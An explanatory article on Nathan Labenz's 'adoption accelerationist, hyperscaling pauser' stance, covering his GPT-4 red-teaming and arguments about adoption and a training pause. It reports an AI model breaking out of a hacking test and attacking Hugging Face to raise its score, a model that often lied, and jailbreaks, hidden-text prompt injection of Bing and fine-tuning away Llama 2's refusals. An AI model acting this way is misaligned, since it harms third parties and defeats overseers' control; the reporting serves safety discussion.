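# Nathan Labenz's "adoption accelerationist, hyperscaling pauser" position on AI

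## What did Labenz mean by the phrase, and how did he come to it?

Nathan Labenz is a technology entrepreneur in Detroit and the host of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about artificial intelligence. In November 2023 he described himself as an "adoption accelerationist and a hyperscaling pauser". He meant that he wanted people to put existing AI systems to use faster and more widely, but wanted developers to stop, for now, training ever larger general models with steeply growing amounts of computing power. He came to both views largely by testing an early version of GPT-4 for two months in 2022, before OpenAI released the model to the public in March 2023.

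### Background

Labenz studied chemistry at Harvard and started several technology products before settling on Waymark, a company whose software makes video advertisements from text, mostly for small businesses. His interest in AI predates the company's. He told Rob Wiblin, in an interview for the podcast of the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, that he had been among the first readers of Eliezer Yudkowsky's online essays on AI about 15 years earlier. At the time, he thought of advanced AI roughly as he thought of an asteroid strike, as something that probably would not happen but that somebody should watch for.

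For most of the 2010s he looked for ways to use AI in his products and found none that worked. In 2017 he hired a graduate student to build a text summariser, but Waymark's customers got nothing useful out of it. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, changed his mind, and by late 2021 a customised version could write a passable first draft of a video script. Labenz stepped down as chief executive in 2022 to run Waymark's AI research and development. At one point he cancelled board meetings and invited the directors to his introductory AI course instead. In his introduction to *Nathan on The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, he said he had changed careers twice in two years, first from running a startup to building AI applications, then to studying AI in general.

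He calls this last occupation "AI scout". A scout tries to find out what AI systems across the whole field can and cannot do, without an argument to defend. Labenz had aimed to have no major blind spots, but by late 2023 he thought no one person could do that, because the number of AI papers appearing each month had roughly doubled in a year.

### How developers train general models

Labenz explained to Wiblin that an AI model has three inputs: data, computing power ("compute"), and an algorithm that sets out how the model learns from the data. Training adjusts a very long list of numbers, the model's weights, until the model's outputs fit the data. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion weights. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, multiplies those by the weights through many successive layers, and turns the result back into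 words. Before about 2020, most models did one small job, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. A general model has learned from such a wide range of text that it can give some sort of decent answer to almost any question.

Scaling means training with more data and more compute, usually on a model with more weights. Engineers measure training compute by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Labenz cited reports that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, and guessed that the next big advance might cost $1 billion or $10 billion. Training at this level needs tens of thousands of specialised chips in one place, which cost around $30,000 each and together draw as much electricity as a small town. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time, and in November 2023 the leading one was GPT-4. Labenz expected perhaps ten companies to train a model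 with 10^26 operations in the following year or two, the level at which a US executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government.

Scale gives a model abilities, and developers then shape how it behaves. In 2022 they usually did this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score the model's answers and further training pushes the model towards answers that score well. If the raters reward only answers that satisfy the request, the model learns to satisfy every request, including harmful ones. Getting it to refuse some requests takes separate work. Labenz was one of the few people outside the laboratories who had seen a powerful model before developers had done that work.

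### Testing GPT-4

OpenAI emailed Waymark access to the model in August 2022, about three months before it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI was still small, with revenue of perhaps $25 million to $30 million that year, and a minor customer that gave good feedback could get early access. Labenz received the email at midnight and started using the model at once. Within hours he was using it in place of web search, and within days he was asking it medical and legal questions, which he preferred to finding a professional and waiting for an appointment. When an OpenAI employee asked him whether the model might be useful in knowledge work, he replied that he would rather consult it than a human doctor.

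The question persuaded him that OpenAI did not quite know what it had built, and he asked to join any safety review. OpenAI put him on its red team, a group of outsiders who try to make a model misbehave before release. In his November 2023 essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Labenz wrote that the group had about 30 people, that half of them took little part, and that most had little skill at writing prompts that got the best from a model. He worked on the red team 80 hours a week, unpaid. He judged the model better than the average person at most tasks and close to expert on routine ones, but unable to make discoveries. For example, it could direct an automated laboratory to synthesise a known chemical but could not find a new cancer drug.

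The controls were far behind the model's capabilities. OpenAI had trained the first version purely to be helpful, and it helped with everything. In one role-play it recommended assassinating prominent people in AI and supplied names. Late in the project OpenAI gave the testers a "safety" version that it expected to refuse dangerous requests. This version refused the most bluntly worded requests, but Labenz got past the refusals within minutes using simple, well-known techniques. OpenAI's staff told him they could not reproduce the failure, so he sent them screenshots.

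Even so, he told OpenAI that he supported the launch of GPT-4. He thought the model might help somebody do something terrible but not catastrophic, and that its benefits far outweighed this risk. He was more worried about the next model, because OpenAI was producing a new generation about every 18 months and he saw no sign that its controls would be ready in time. This advice already contained both parts of his later position, a year before he is known to have named it.

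Labenz asked whether OpenAI had set conditions for release, and what it would do if it could not control a stronger model. The staff answered that they had a plan but could not discuss it. Labenz consulted a few acquaintances in AI safety research, who sent him to a member of OpenAI's board. The board member had seen a demonstration of the model but had never used it. Astonished, Labenz urged the board member to try it and to look into the gap between its abilities and the controls. Meanwhile, another tester had told OpenAI about Labenz's conversations. The red team's managers removed him from the programme in a video meeting for talking to outsiders, and the board member wrote to say that OpenAI would now handle the matter internally. Labenz considered going to a newspaper or a member of Congress, but decided to wait.

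The story rests almost entirely on Labenz's word. He told it a year after the event, kept nearly everyone else in it anonymous, and warned that repeated recall might have distorted his memory of the board meeting. He had also seen only a narrow part of OpenAI's safety work at a very early stage. The staff told him so at the time, and he later accepted that there was a good deal of truth in this.

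OpenAI's conduct over the following year changed his mind. It launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with GPT-3.5, a weaker model, although GPT-4 was already finished. Labenz saw this as a way to test the safety methods at lower stakes. He reran his red-team tests on the first day and found the refusals much harder to get around, though still far from secure. In January 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive, said publicly that the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us". Labenz also learned that a large group at Microsoft had been studying GPT-4 in parallel. In July OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new "Superalignment" team, which had four years to work out how to control AI more capable than people. OpenAI and its main competitors then committed at the White House to independent testing of their frontier models before release. By August Labenz was writing to Wiblin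 that he could hardly imagine a better "game board" for the arrival of human-level AI.

Labenz's trust in OpenAI had limits. One of his red-team tests had the model play a fraudster who coaxes personal information out of a victim, and it worked on every version of GPT-4 for a year, although he reported it each time. The version OpenAI previewed in November 2023 refused the most flagrant form but complied with a subtler one. Labenz had kept quiet about this partly because OpenAI featured Waymark on its website and he did not want to harm the relationship. That commercial motive is a reason to discount his praise of the company a little, but hardly his criticism, which it gave him reason to withhold. He concluded that OpenAI's safety effort was serious and certainly not negligent, but that nobody yet knew whether it would be enough.

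### The wording and its condition

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Labenz thought his experience might help explain the board's mistrust and made it public that week, on his podcast and in the essay. Wiblin cautioned that this interpretation conflicted somewhat with reports that the dispute had not been about safety.

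Near the end of the essay, Labenz calls himself "an adoption accelerationist and a hyper-scaling pauser". He wrote this when Altman's return looked likely but was not yet settled, several days before the better-known use on 80,000 Hours. He may have used the phrase even earlier. He argued that people were only beginning to find out what GPT-4 could do, and asked "why rush to train a 100X bigger model" when many feared that such a model might end the world. He wanted researchers to work first on control and on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, until they could demonstrate that models were reliable. After that, more scaling "might again make sense". He therefore meant "pauser" literally, as someone asking for a conditional delay rather than a permanent ban.

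In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Labenz attached a condition to the label as a whole. Wiblin recorded the interview on 27 November and published it on 22 December as episode 176. When they discussed whether OpenAI had been right to release GPT-4, Wiblin said the release had done some good by alerting governments and scholars who would otherwise have lost another year. Labenz agreed, and added that GPT-4 was useful to ordinary people, especially those who cannot afford a lawyer or a doctor. He said he was a great believer in the upside, "at least up to a point", the point at which people might no longer be able to control the situation. He called himself an adoption accelerationist and a hyperscaling pauser for as long as AI remained in "this kind of sweet spot", which he hoped would not be too brief.

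Each time he used "sweet spot" in the conversation, he meant that GPT-4 was powerful enough to be very valuable economically but not powerful enough to be very dangerous. He offered no test for when that stage would end, only a guess that "all bets are off" by GPT-5. His enthusiasm for adoption therefore applied to AI about as strong as GPT-4. Someone who shared his reasoning could consistently oppose the wide release of a later, more dangerous model.

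### The audience he had in mind

Labenz recorded his podcast episode on the firing on 21 November, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Before discussing OpenAI, he voiced support for "accelerating the adoption of existing AI technology". He read out new findings on the safety of self-driving cars and on GPT-4's skill at medical diagnosis, called this his "accelerationist prayer", and asked his co-host, Erik Torenberg, whether he had established his credentials. Torenberg agreed that he had extended the olive branch. The hour of the episode that 80,000 Hours rebroadcast does not contain the two-part label, but it clearly includes the adoption half of the idea.

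Labenz was open that the gesture was partly tactical. He wanted some credibility and common ground with accelerationists, who favour developing and releasing technology as fast as possible. He added that the findings mattered in themselves. There is good reason to believe him, since he had privately told OpenAI in 2022, when he had no accelerationists to win over, that he preferred its model to a doctor. His politics were also close to theirs. He described himself to Wiblin as "broadly speaking, a lifelong libertarian" while defending the government's reporting rule for the largest models. In the essay he wrote that it pained him, as a libertarian and techno-optimist, to conclude that some AI systems would soon be too powerful for unrestricted use.

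Labenz was also worried about the tone of the debate. In episode 177 of 80,000 Hours, the second half of the same interview, he recalled that in January 2023 the people discussing AI on Twitter had mostly been researchers and enthusiasts cheering each other on. By November that still went on, but he also saw more hostility. He thought people who had been in the field longer mostly argued better than the anonymous accounts and self-promoters now crowding in. More than 35 venture capital firms had just signed a mild set of voluntary commitments on responsible AI, and accelerationists, some of them at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), responded with fury and calls for a boycott. Labenz found this baffling and thought it was bad tactics for anyone who hoped to avoid regulation. He was equally impatient with people on the safety side who called Altman a mass murderer. He said his role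 was to give the generals an accurate picture, and that he was "not the general" himself. The label fits that modest role a little awkwardly, because it is a view about what developers ought to do. But it does combine something accelerationists want with something safety advocates want, and Labenz had his own reasons for wanting both.

Labenz kept talking to the accelerationist side. In October 2025, he and Torenberg debated GPT-5 and the pace of AI progress in *Is AI Slowing Down?* on a16z's podcast.

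## Why does he want today's AI adopted quickly?

Labenz thinks that AI at about the level of GPT-4 already helps people who cannot pay for experts, and that in some work, such as driving, AI already does less harm than people do. He also thinks society will cope better with powerful AI if it has first lived with weaker AI.

### Expertise for people who cannot buy it

Labenz told 80,000 Hours that GPT-4 made him about three times faster at writing software, but he based his case on people who lack his money and his access to experts in many fields. He gave the example of a friend of a friend who was in legal trouble, could not afford a lawyer, and was taking advice from an acquaintance who probably was not one. Labenz suspected the advice was bad, and GPT-4's answer confirmed his suspicion.

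His other example came from Detroit, where many people are poor and the city struggles to work out which benefits each of them qualifies for. Staff have more case files than they can read properly. An AI could go through all of them and flag likely entitlements for a person to check. It would not have to be very accurate to be useful, since otherwise nobody would look closely at many of the files. But somebody at the city would have to set the system up and control its quality, which Labenz said takes work, so adoption in his sense means more than giving people access to a chatbot.

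The same goes for education. Wiblin expected children who were keen to learn to do so very fast from an AI with the patience of a well-informed adult. An AI tutor does little for a child who doesn't ask it questions.

### Driving

Labenz's favourite case is the self-driving car. On his podcast in November 2023, he read out a study from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and the reinsurer Swiss Re. *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023) compared liability claims against Waymo with those against private drivers in the same zip codes. People make these claims against whoever they hold responsible for an injury or damage. In 3.8 million miles with nobody at the wheel, Waymo had no bodily injury claims, compared with 1.11 per million miles for human drivers. It had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26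 for human drivers.

At the human rate, 3.8 million miles would produce about 4.2 injury claims. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, they would have a 1.5% chance of having none over that distance. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the absence of claims, but the risk was not necessarily close to zero. A true rate of about 0.79 claims per million miles, only 29% below the human rate, would still produce no claims one time in twenty. The evidence on property damage is stronger, with about three claims where the human rate predicts twelve. Deaths are much rarer, so this mileage provides almost no evidence about them. Waymo had made a similar point about severe crashes in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covered 6.1 million miles and warned that low counts "only provide performance bounds".

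The human baseline is also uncertain because it relies on Swiss Re's estimate of how far its insured drivers travelled each year, which *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) notes may be inaccurate. If those drivers drove more miles than Swiss Re assumed, their real claim rate was lower and Waymo's advantage smaller.

A larger set of 35 million miles, with a trained specialist watching from the driver's seat, had 92% fewer injury claims than the baseline, according to Carrier Management (2023), an insurance trade publication. But that result reflects both the software and the specialist. The same article reports that when trained staff drove Waymo's cars by hand for 14 million miles, injury claims were 45% below the baseline and property damage claims were 34% below. Some of the advantage over ordinary motorists may therefore come from professional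 drivers or well-kept vehicles rather than AI.

Labenz took the companies' safety figures with "a little bit of a grain of salt". He said he did not know how often Waymo's staff intervened remotely. He had also taken an eight-hour road trip in a friend's self-driving Tesla, which performed well but handed control back to him in a thunderstorm. A system that can decline the hardest conditions will look safer than it is. Even if the figures were off by a factor of two or so, he thought the cars would be as safe as human drivers.

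Later evidence has strengthened his case, at least for Waymo. A second study with Swiss Re covered 25 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the gap. Waymo's latest figures, which count crashes regardless of fault, cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five US urban areas through June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. There were about three of these more serious crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance.

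Waymo did this analysis itself, though it used methods from peer-reviewed papers and published the data so that others could repeat it. The comparison leaves out freeways, none of the cities gets much snow, and Waymo has driven too few miles to test for a difference in deaths alone. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures do not show that Waymo is safer than a careful, sober driver. For Labenz's purpose, the average driver is the right comparison, because that is roughly who the cars would replace. But the result does not apply to other companies' cars or to roads where Waymo has not driven.

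Labenz wanted government to help, even with steps as small as trimming the trees that hide stop signs in his neighbourhood. He expected China to make such changes sooner than the United States. Waiting for a perfect system also has a downside. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

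### Medicine

The medical finding that Labenz read out was weaker evidence. It came from a Twitter summary by one of the Harvard Medical School researchers who had tested GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. They tested it on 934 difficult image cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on 69 clinicopathological conferences, in which doctors reason through a written case. GPT-4V did better than the human respondents overall, at every level of difficulty, across skin tones, and on every type of image except radiology, where it matched them. But it missed some obvious diagnoses, and it got worse when the researchers added images to text that was already informative. The researcher concluded that studies of people and AI working together were still needed.

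Labenz disagreed with the last point, or at least with waiting for such studies, and would "put this in the hands of people now". A self-driving car can injure somebody before anyone has time to object, whereas a patient can think over a suggested diagnosis and take it to a doctor. He thought the AI was far better than nothing for a patient with no doctor.

This is a reasonable argument about second opinions, but the study does not test it. In a published case, somebody has already examined the patient and picked out the facts that matter. A person at home has to decide what to type and may leave out a symptom that would change the answer. Labenz himself stressed that GPT-4 does well with good context and is easily thrown off without it. A model's score on written cases may therefore be a poor guide to how well patients do with its help.

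One of his stories also falls outside the safe case he described. When one of his children was unwell, GPT-4 suggested the problem was not serious, and his wife was satisfied that they did not need a doctor. The AI's opinion replaced the doctor's instead of adding to it. A false alarm would have led to an unnecessary appointment, but false reassurance could have done much more harm, and no doctor would have been there to catch the mistake.

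In episode 177 of 80,000 Hours, Labenz suggested a more cautious arrangement, in which AI could answer patients' questions while a human doctor reviewed and signed off on any treatment. He was discussing Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google. Doctors had preferred its answers to other doctors' on eight of nine measures, but mostly by margins so narrow that he thought it fair to call the result a tie. He thought the arrangement might be as good an outcome as one could hope for, though he was not sure it was the best one.

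### Learning from weaker systems

In 2022 Labenz considered OpenAI's argument for early release self-serving. By August 2023 he thought it was more likely than not to be right. Data and chips were accumulating whether or not OpenAI released its models, and the algorithm that turned them into a capable model was surprisingly simple. The smallest versions of the transformer, the design behind GPT-4, probably take fewer than 50 lines of code. He thought that if researchers somehow lost the transformer, they would soon find something comparable. Keeping a model secret would therefore not hold back the capability for long, and people would first encounter it in a stronger form, with no experience of anything like it.

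Releasing models also draws in people who would otherwise ignore AI. Labenz said GPT-3 was not good enough to make an economist or a doctor change their research plans, but GPT-4 was. Wiblin added that governance and safety research had started so far behind that a year of public attention might speed them up proportionally more than it sped up AI itself, though neither had measured this.

Some problems with AI are hard to discover in a laboratory. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub, put invisible text on his website instructing AI agents to tell people that he was known for his good looks and superior intelligence, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot did so. This showed that anyone who can publish a web page can slip instructions to an AI that reads it. The release of Llama 2 exposed a more serious problem. Meta trained the model to refuse harmful requests and then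 published its weights. Researchers found that they could remove the refusals with about 100 examples and a few dollars of further training.

The Llama 2 case also shows the argument's limits. Meta could not take the weights back, and the lesson was useful only if developers acted on it. Labenz did not know whether Meta would act on it, since the company had already said it planned to release a model as good as GPT-4 in the same way. He thought gradual release was better than a sudden leap, but he did not claim it would be enough.

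### How much risk the upside justifies

Late in episode 176, Wiblin raised the question of whether AI's long-term promise justifies taking some risk. He opposed a permanent ban because AI might one day enjoy kinds of value that people cannot imagine, and he said preventing that for ever would be selfish. AI might also reduce other dangers, such as pandemics. But he thought humanity could take a few extra years to decide what it wanted to create.

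Labenz broadly agreed, and cited the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* to explain why waiting would do little harm. The book ranks AI as the likeliest cause of human extinction and engineered pathogens as the next, with natural disasters such as supervolcanoes far behind. If that is right, a short delay adds little danger from anything except pathogens. For Labenz, the distant upside is a reason not to give up on advanced AI, but not a reason to hurry it. He wants today's AI adopted quickly because people could benefit from it now.

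### Two kinds of safety

Labenz calls both self-driving cars and GPT-4 safe enough to spread, but for different reasons. A self-driving car is a narrow system, built for one task, and getting better at driving doesn't give it other abilities. "It's not going to start doing science one day by surprise," he said in episode 177. It can kill someone, but human drivers already kill many people. GPT-4 is general, so Labenz argued instead that its abilities were limited. It did not seem to him capable of major cyberattacks, could not work on its own for long, and could help with a biological weapon only if the user was already clever.

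The difference matters more as AI improves. Engineers can make a car's software much better without giving it new aims or new subjects, so the argument from narrowness still holds. The argument from weakness holds only while models are weak, and someone has to check it again for each new model, which is why Labenz attached his sweet-spot condition to adoption.

Keeping an AI system narrow limits what it can do unexpectedly, but people can still build it to do harm. Labenz was uneasy about autonomous military drones, which can be as narrow as self-driving cars, and called the prospect of them flying around ready to attack "easily dystopian".

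### Harms he concedes

Labenz thinks today's AI can do harm. He expected language models to make scams much easier, and worried that people would stop trusting any message from a stranger. He was puzzled that criminals had been so slow to start using them. The best explanation he had heard was that anyone skilled enough to automate fraud could get a well-paid job instead.

He was more personally worried about artificial companions for children. After interviewing the head of Replika, which makes a virtual friend, he had mixed feelings. Lonely people had become attached to even the crude early versions, and he did not begrudge them the comfort. But the newer ones were becoming good enough to compete with ordinary friendships, and companies under pressure to grow would probably design them to be addictive. He advised parents to give their children ChatGPT, which was not designed to act as a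 friend, and to be wary of apps that were.

He was angriest about police using face recognition carelessly. Some US departments had arrested people based only on a software match, when a basic check would have shown that they could not have been at the scene. He wanted a rule requiring police to find further evidence before making an arrest, but not a ban, because some matches are correct. He also suggested that governments regulate their own use of AI first.

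He generally prefers remedies like this. He would hold developers liable when their products hurt people, and thought existing product liability law might be nearly enough. He doubted that Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what users post, would cover an AI's own words. He also backed the historian Yuval Noah Harari's proposal that an AI must always say that it is an AI. He feared that heavier rules on ordinary uses would push people towards worse tools or a black market. For example, a Canadian historian told Labenz he was using Llama 2 to process archives because Anthropic's Claude 2, which Labenz thought better suited to long documents, was not available in Canada.

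These remedies fit some of the harms better than others. A rule on arrests directly addresses the face recognition problem. Liability works when an injured person can identify a company and prove that its product caused the harm, which is difficult for a child who has slowly withdrawn from other children. An anonymous fraudster running a downloaded model has every reason to ignore both liability and a labelling rule, so neither will do much to stop the fraud.

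## Why would he pause the largest training runs, and what would the pause cover?

Labenz wants a pause because developers are improving AI's capabilities faster than their ability to control it. In 2023 he meant to restrain only the few companies that could afford the largest training runs, and he said little about enforcement. By September 2026 he was leaning towards calling for an actual pause and had begun to say what it should not cover.

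### The argument

Labenz made the case for a pause in his November 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours. GPT-4 could write code at close to a human level, but OpenAI's control over it was patchy. It was hard to make the model say something racist, but it would readily help with most other things, good or bad. He thought that over the previous couple of years, capabilities had improved much more than controls.

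Developers also could not tell what the next model would be able to do. They can use its compute and data to predict its loss, a measure of how badly it guesses the next piece of text, but they cannot work out from the loss which new tasks it will manage. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at GPT-4's launch that staff each had a favourite task that the old model failed, and checked whether the new one could do it. Labenz took this to mean that they were guessing. Brockman later suggested that OpenAI could predict new abilities, but Altman said he could not tell what GPT-5 would do that GPT-4 couldn't. Labenz thought much of the danger lay in abilities that nobody expected. In episode 177 of 80,000 Hours he named some to watch for, including deceiving the user, making original discoveries and carrying out long plans without help.

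OpenAI was meanwhile aiming for AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. It had recently made "AGI focus" its first core value and declared everything else out of scope. Labenz believed OpenAI was serious about this goal because Altman's earlier hints about GPT-4 had matched what Labenz saw when he tested the model, and he guessed that the company was one to three breakthroughs away from AGI. He did not think it prudent to build something better than people at almost everything with no clear way to control it. He pointed out that humans had wiped out many other species, including their closest relatives, at first without thinking about it.

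He objected to building the first AGI that works, which he compared to marrying the first person you date, but he did not conclude that nobody should ever build AGI. The argument holds even if disaster is unlikely, as long as the downsides of waiting are small compared with the risk. Someone who rejects it has to show that controls will catch up without a pause, or that a pause would make things worse.

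### Have capabilities kept outrunning controls?

Capabilities have kept growing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* (2026), it scored perfectly on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and found two previously unknown software flaws that nobody had asked it to look for. In The Cognitive Revolution's February 2026 interview *Success without Dignity?*, Labenz said the latest models were as good as the senior doctors treating his son for cancer. OpenAI had worked with more than 250 doctors on its medical models, which now graded AI answers better than the doctors did.

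The most alarming failure of control came in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a hacking test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says the model acted autonomously to get a higher score, and that OpenAI paused its model training in response. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. Some agents had crashed their software containers so the rest of the group could learn something, which Labenz called a qualitatively new behaviour. He also complained that OpenAI had let the investigators see only about a thousand transcripts, from seven days of an event that lasted months.

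The attack is strong evidence that OpenAI's controls were inadequate in practice, but weaker evidence about how hard the problem is for a careful developer. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, recorded in August 2026, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Labenz that the test environment had internet access and that nobody had looked at it for a week. Ordinary precautions might have prevented the attack. But Mowshowitz thought it mattered more that the model had tried at all, since it would have recognised within seconds, if asked, that nobody wanted this.

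Some controls have improved. Labenz said in February that the best methods for giving models the intended aims were working better than he had expected. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, called Astra better aligned than the company's previous models but less monitorable, meaning people could learn less from its written reasoning. This is a serious loss, because developers rely heavily on that reasoning to catch bad behaviour. Labenz's premise still holds despite the improvements.

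Customers might push developers to close the gap. Labenz reported that the researcher David Dalrymple had cut his estimate of the chance of catastrophe from around 70% to under 5%, partly because he expects the market to punish bad behaviour. Mowshowitz was unconvinced, saying that people knew OpenAI's o3 model often lied but used it anyway because it was the best at reasoning.

### Many specialised models

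In 2023, Wiblin suggested that developers could instead build many models, each very good at one kind of work, and put off combining those abilities until they knew how to control the result. Labenz agreed, and credited the idea to the researcher Eric Drexler, who calls it "comprehensive AI services". A company might offer 20 models, with one for writing and another for code, and let the user pick. Labenz thought the set would be much less dangerous than a single model that could do everything, if each model had large gaps in its abilities.

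Specialised models would lack the generality that Labenz valued. He liked being able to ask ChatGPT anything. Training on everything had also produced the most powerful models so far, so specialised ones might be worse even at their own tasks. Wiblin thought the approach could gain a few years but would not last, because somebody would eventually build the general version.

By mid-2024, Labenz had a promising example. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Case for Cautious AI Optimism, from the Consistently Candid podcast*, he described how OpenAI had given GPT-4 further training in law for a company called Harvey, using perhaps 10% to 20% more compute. He recalled that evaluators preferred the result well over 90% of the time, whereas users preferred the newest general GPT-4 to the original only about 70% of the time.

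The Harvey example is good evidence that developers can make AI more useful without scaling. It is much weaker evidence that specializing a model makes it safer, because Harvey's model started as GPT-4 and presumably kept most of its general abilities. To make a model safe by keeping it narrow, developers would have to remove abilities or never teach them. Mowshowitz doubted that even this would last, since further training might teach the model the missing subject.

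### Where the limit would fall

Labenz wanted the government to focus on the largest models and leave small models and most applications alone. Only a few companies own enough hardware to train the largest models, and the clusters required are hard to hide. When a guest on his podcast worried about the new reporting rule, Labenz calculated that the guest's company would need at least 1,000 times more compute before the rule applied to it. Labenz did not believe critics who thought OpenAI supported such rules to shut out competitors, because OpenAI was already well ahead without the rules.

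The rule was the one in the October 2023 executive order, with its threshold of 10^26 operations. The H100, a leading AI chip of the time, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. The hardware needed is therefore:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A cluster of 20,000 chips would take about 145 days to reach the higher threshold. At $30,000 and 700 watts a chip, the cluster would cost $600 million and draw 14 megawatts, not counting cooling or other equipment. Labenz also praised a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained on biological sequences, because AI may become superhuman at reading DNA long before it does at language. Twenty chips, costing $600,000, could reach the lower threshold in the same 145 days, so far more organisations could cross it.

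The order required companies only to report these training runs, not to pause them, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

It is also easier to find a large cluster than to know what it is being used for. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that the scale of AI infrastructure complicates any attempt to monitor a slowdown. Labenz wants to stop only the training, but the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, so an inspector would have to determine which they were being used for.

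### Getting round a compute limit

The main technical objection is that a limit on training compute gets weaker as algorithms improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10^26 operations of training today will take a tenth as many in a little over two years.

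Sarah Hastings Woodhouse, who interviewed Labenz in 2024, had removed the pause symbol from her Twitter name because of this problem. She had read that anyone could now reproduce GPT-2, a leading model five years earlier, for $20. She feared that if the control problem took a long time to solve, a pause would end with dangerous AI in everybody's hands. She thought it might be better to build it while only a few companies could, since they had some chance of doing so safely.

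Labenz answered that there would be time. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, which would not fit on an ordinary hard drive. The efficiency gains also took very skilled teams, and he guessed that the public would need a couple of years to catch up with what OpenAI and Google had.

He is probably right about laptops. A single H100 would need about 7,900 years to perform 10^26 operations. If the compute required kept halving every eight months, it would take about eight and a half years before one chip could train an equivalent model in a year. But 200 chips, costing $6 million, could do it after three and a half years. Small companies could therefore undermine a pause that lasted only slightly longer than the couple of years he had in mind.

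Large companies could do so sooner. Zach Bratun-Glennon, an investor at the venture firm Gradient, estimates that the best closed models are about four months ahead of openly available ones. A pause might widen that gap, because many open models have been trained on the output of frontier models, and their developers would have no new frontier models to copy. The pause would still have to cover the companies that make open models.

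Developers have also found ways to improve models without enlarging pretraining, the first stage of training. Pretraining had become very expensive, and Labenz said in February 2026 that reinforcement learning had for a time given much more improvement for the money. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving problems, and works best in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A limit on total training compute still covers this work, but the same number of operations now produces more capability. Models also do better when they reason for longer before answering, and a training limit does not cover that computing because it happens after training.

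In September 2026 Labenz proposed that companies instead agree to limit opaque serial depth, the number of steps of computation a model can take before it has to put its thinking into words. This would protect people's ability to monitor a model but would not stop it from becoming more capable. Mowshowitz wanted to restrict training runs, and perhaps how much companies can use their unreleased models. He argued that merely delaying releases would leave developers using ever stronger models in private to build the next ones.

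### China

Another common objection is that if American companies stop, Chinese companies will carry on. Labenz answered in 2023 that nobody knew what China would do, and praised Altman for saying so. He added that racing ahead might not keep the technology from China, which could steal it as the Soviet Union had stolen atomic bomb secrets. Wiblin argued from game theory that a few players can often cooperate if they deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others are doing. An agreement is therefore possible, but only if each country can see what the other is training.

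In 2024 Labenz said that China's government seemed to regard AI as a possible threat to its own power and so had a reason to be careful. He listed this among eight reasons for hope and called it the one most likely to fail. After a visit to China, he told Mowshowitz in 2026 that the authorities already reviewed models before release and had delayed some. The delays show that the government can restrain its companies, though limiting training would be a much bigger step than reviewing releases. Labenz also said he would rather bet on cooperation between people than on researchers' ability to steer AI. These are good reasons not to treat a race as inevitable, but they do not show that the United States could safely pause alone for years.

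### What he left open in 2023

Labenz gave only a rough length for the pause, "a couple of years, at a minimum", and thought somewhat longer would be sensible too. He proposed no law or treaty to enforce it. His closest suggestion was an appeal to OpenAI's staff, who had just shown they had more power than the board. He thought the government might step in if 35 of them, about 5%, said publicly that something was wrong and that they were willing to leave.

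He also did not say what evidence would end the pause. In his essay, he asked researchers to demonstrate that models were reliable, but without a specified test, a developer could claim at any time to have done so.

### What he has said since

When Hastings Woodhouse asked in 2024 whether he meant "pauser" literally, Labenz said he would probably end up endorsing "a little pause either now or in 1 more generation". He thought one more round of scaling would probably be fine, and that nobody could stop it because training had begun. He was more relaxed than in 2023, when he had said that all bets were off by GPT-5. He said he would be willing to chain himself to a fence at some level of scale, but not yet. He connected the two parts of his label by arguing that people might be more willing to wait for the next model if they understood how useful existing AI was.

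He is not known to have called for a pause in 2025. In February 2026 he was a little more hopeful that developers could build reliably good AI, although he still put the chance of catastrophe between 10% and 90%.

The Hugging Face attack alarmed Labenz and others. Altman said the industry might have to pace AI development so society could prepare, and employees of the leading companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". On 31 August, Labenz said he had never been closer to calling for a pause. On 4 September, the day after Astra's release, he recalled that he had long called himself an adoption accelerationist and hyperscaling pauser. He said he was now "reluctantly" coming to think it might be time for "some form of a pause", or perhaps a "pacing".

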